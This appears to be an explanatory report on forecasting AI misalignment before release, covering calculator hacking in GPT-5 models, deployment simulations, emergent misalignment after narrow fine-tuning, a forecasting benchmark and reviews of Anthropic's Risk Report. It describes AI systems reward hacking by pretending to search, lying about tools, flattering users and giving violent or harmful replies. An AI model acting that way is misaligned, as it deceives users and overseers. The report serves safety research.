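The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. The answer may well be right, so the user has little reason to suspect anything, and may trust it more because the model seems to have looked something up.

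Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT conversations across the four releases. When the researchers later simulated that release, the automated audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI would have had a warning if it had run the audit before release. This is the best evidence in the study that a developer can discover a kind of failure nobody has named yet before users encounter it. However, it is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

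The rate of calculator hacking was hard to forecast even after the failure had been named. The simulation predicted that it would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

An error like this can arise because users write different things to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Since the messages came from GPT-5.4's actual users, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Differences between the simulation and the product were the main cause of the largest errors. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

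The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce, because repeating a web search or opening a file again may give a different result.

What users ask also changes over time. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI sometimes updated a model's instructions during that time, which may explain part of the variation. Using only the most recent conversations might improve the forecasts, but no forecast made before release can cover everything that will happen during a model's months of use.

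### Agents and outside auditors

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites. An unreleased model can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, since it might cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

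They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds, about the rate expected from guessing. They then used the method to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, but don't report how the forecast compared with its actual behaviour.

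Outside auditors can't use OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models. By the rule of three, a sample of this size has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of replies.

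The public conversations worked fairly well despite their age. Williams and colleagues report that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate when tested with WildChat. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and people now use models for much longer tasks.

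### Failures that training causes unexpectedly

A developer can simulate a deployment only after training the model. Foreseeing a failure from the training data would be cheaper and safer, but a 2025 finding showed how hard that can be. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to code. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

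Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. They have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and even on harmless material, such as statements of unusual artistic taste.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. AI safety experts who answered a preregistered survey did not foresee it either, according to Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026). A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on programming would have found insecure code, as expected, and would have had no particular reason to ask for its views on humanity.

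It is harder to measure the size of the effect than to show that it exists. Domingues and colleagues note that most studies use few questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and that the measured rate depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer. They tested eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour and found that models with almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in what they did wrong. A developer with a correct forecast of the overall rate would therefore still not know whether to expect flattery or dangerous instructions.

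Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its activations on the training examples and on 822 ordinary user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer. They measured how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training examples. They then fine-tuned the model and used GPT-5.4 to score its answers from 0 to 100 for "evilness".

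The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Changing the format of the data but not its content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, reduced the share of misaligned answers by about half on average.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. The researchers calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the random variation, and they reported the layer of each model where it was strongest. Many other layers showed the same pattern, so the relationship is probably real. But distance only predicts which prompts will bring out the worst answers once fine-tuning has made a model misbehave. In early 2025, a developer would still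 have needed a reason to expect misbehaviour and to score the answers for evilness.

### Forecasting from the training data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone can predict such failures before training. Their AlignmentForecastBench, published in September 2026, has over 5,000 questions. Each is about whether training a given model on a given set of examples would make a particular failure significantly more common. One question might be whether training GPT-4.1 on a set of business advice would make it more sycophantic.

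To find the answers, the researchers fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and gave each one multiple-choice questions about 16 failures. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four possible replies enthusiastically agrees. They then tested forecasters on 426 cases that paired the five strongest models with datasets they had set aside. The failure became significantly more common in about 22% of these cases.

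| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| 17 leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with four extra measurements | 0.79 |
| Structured method with the same four measurements | 0.80 |

Even very capable models were about as accurate as random guessing when asked directly. On a version of the test in which half the possible failures occurred, Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%.

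The structured method uses a simple statistical formula to turn four measurements into a probability. The first two are how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. For the other two, a language model reads the training data and rates how strongly the data push towards that failure and towards misbehaviour of any kind.

When GPT-5.6 Sol had the same measurements as the formula, it ranked the cases almost as well, although its probabilities were less accurate. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore came from the measurements. The models asked directly saw only 100 training examples and no record of earlier outcomes, so their poor results don't show that they would fail with the same information.

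The structured method was right only 69.7% of the time on the balanced test. It also predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match what a model does in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, the models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. Each training run used about 1,000 examples, far fewer than developers use for a commercial model.

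Every question in the benchmark names the failure, so a good score doesn't show that a forecaster could have thought of emergent misalignment unprompted. One measurement that may help is the strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged after training. A developer might therefore be able to use a high value to predict that something will go wrong, without knowing what. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by hiding some failures from the forecaster, but have not yet done so.

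### Ruling out failures nobody has named

Williams and colleagues made one forecast about unknown failures, predicting that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies. After the release, they audited about 700,000 conversations and found none.

The 0.003% comes from a calculation like the rule of three, but with a stricter condition. The researchers assumed they would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in their audit. At a rate of 0.00286%, a behaviour would appear 20 times on average, and the chance of its appearing fewer than ten times is 0.5%. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

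The assumption about the audit is harder to defend than the arithmetic. The evidence for it is that the audit detected calculator hacking, but the auditing agents in AuditBench missed many behaviours that researchers had planted. Even if the audit were perfect, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

Developers also have to assess failures that are too serious to wait for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, meaning tendencies that a model's developers did not intend, and treats known and unknown misalignment separately. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It bases the second claim on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to be adversarial, how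 it trained the current models, and tests of those models. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

METR reviewed two parts of this assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had less access to information than Anthropic later described in an announcement about independent evaluators. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but removed nothing. A review based on a developer's own account can test the reasoning, but it is unlikely to find a failure that the developer's tests missed.

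The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published on 5 November and concerns AI's role in speeding up AI research. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for this review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
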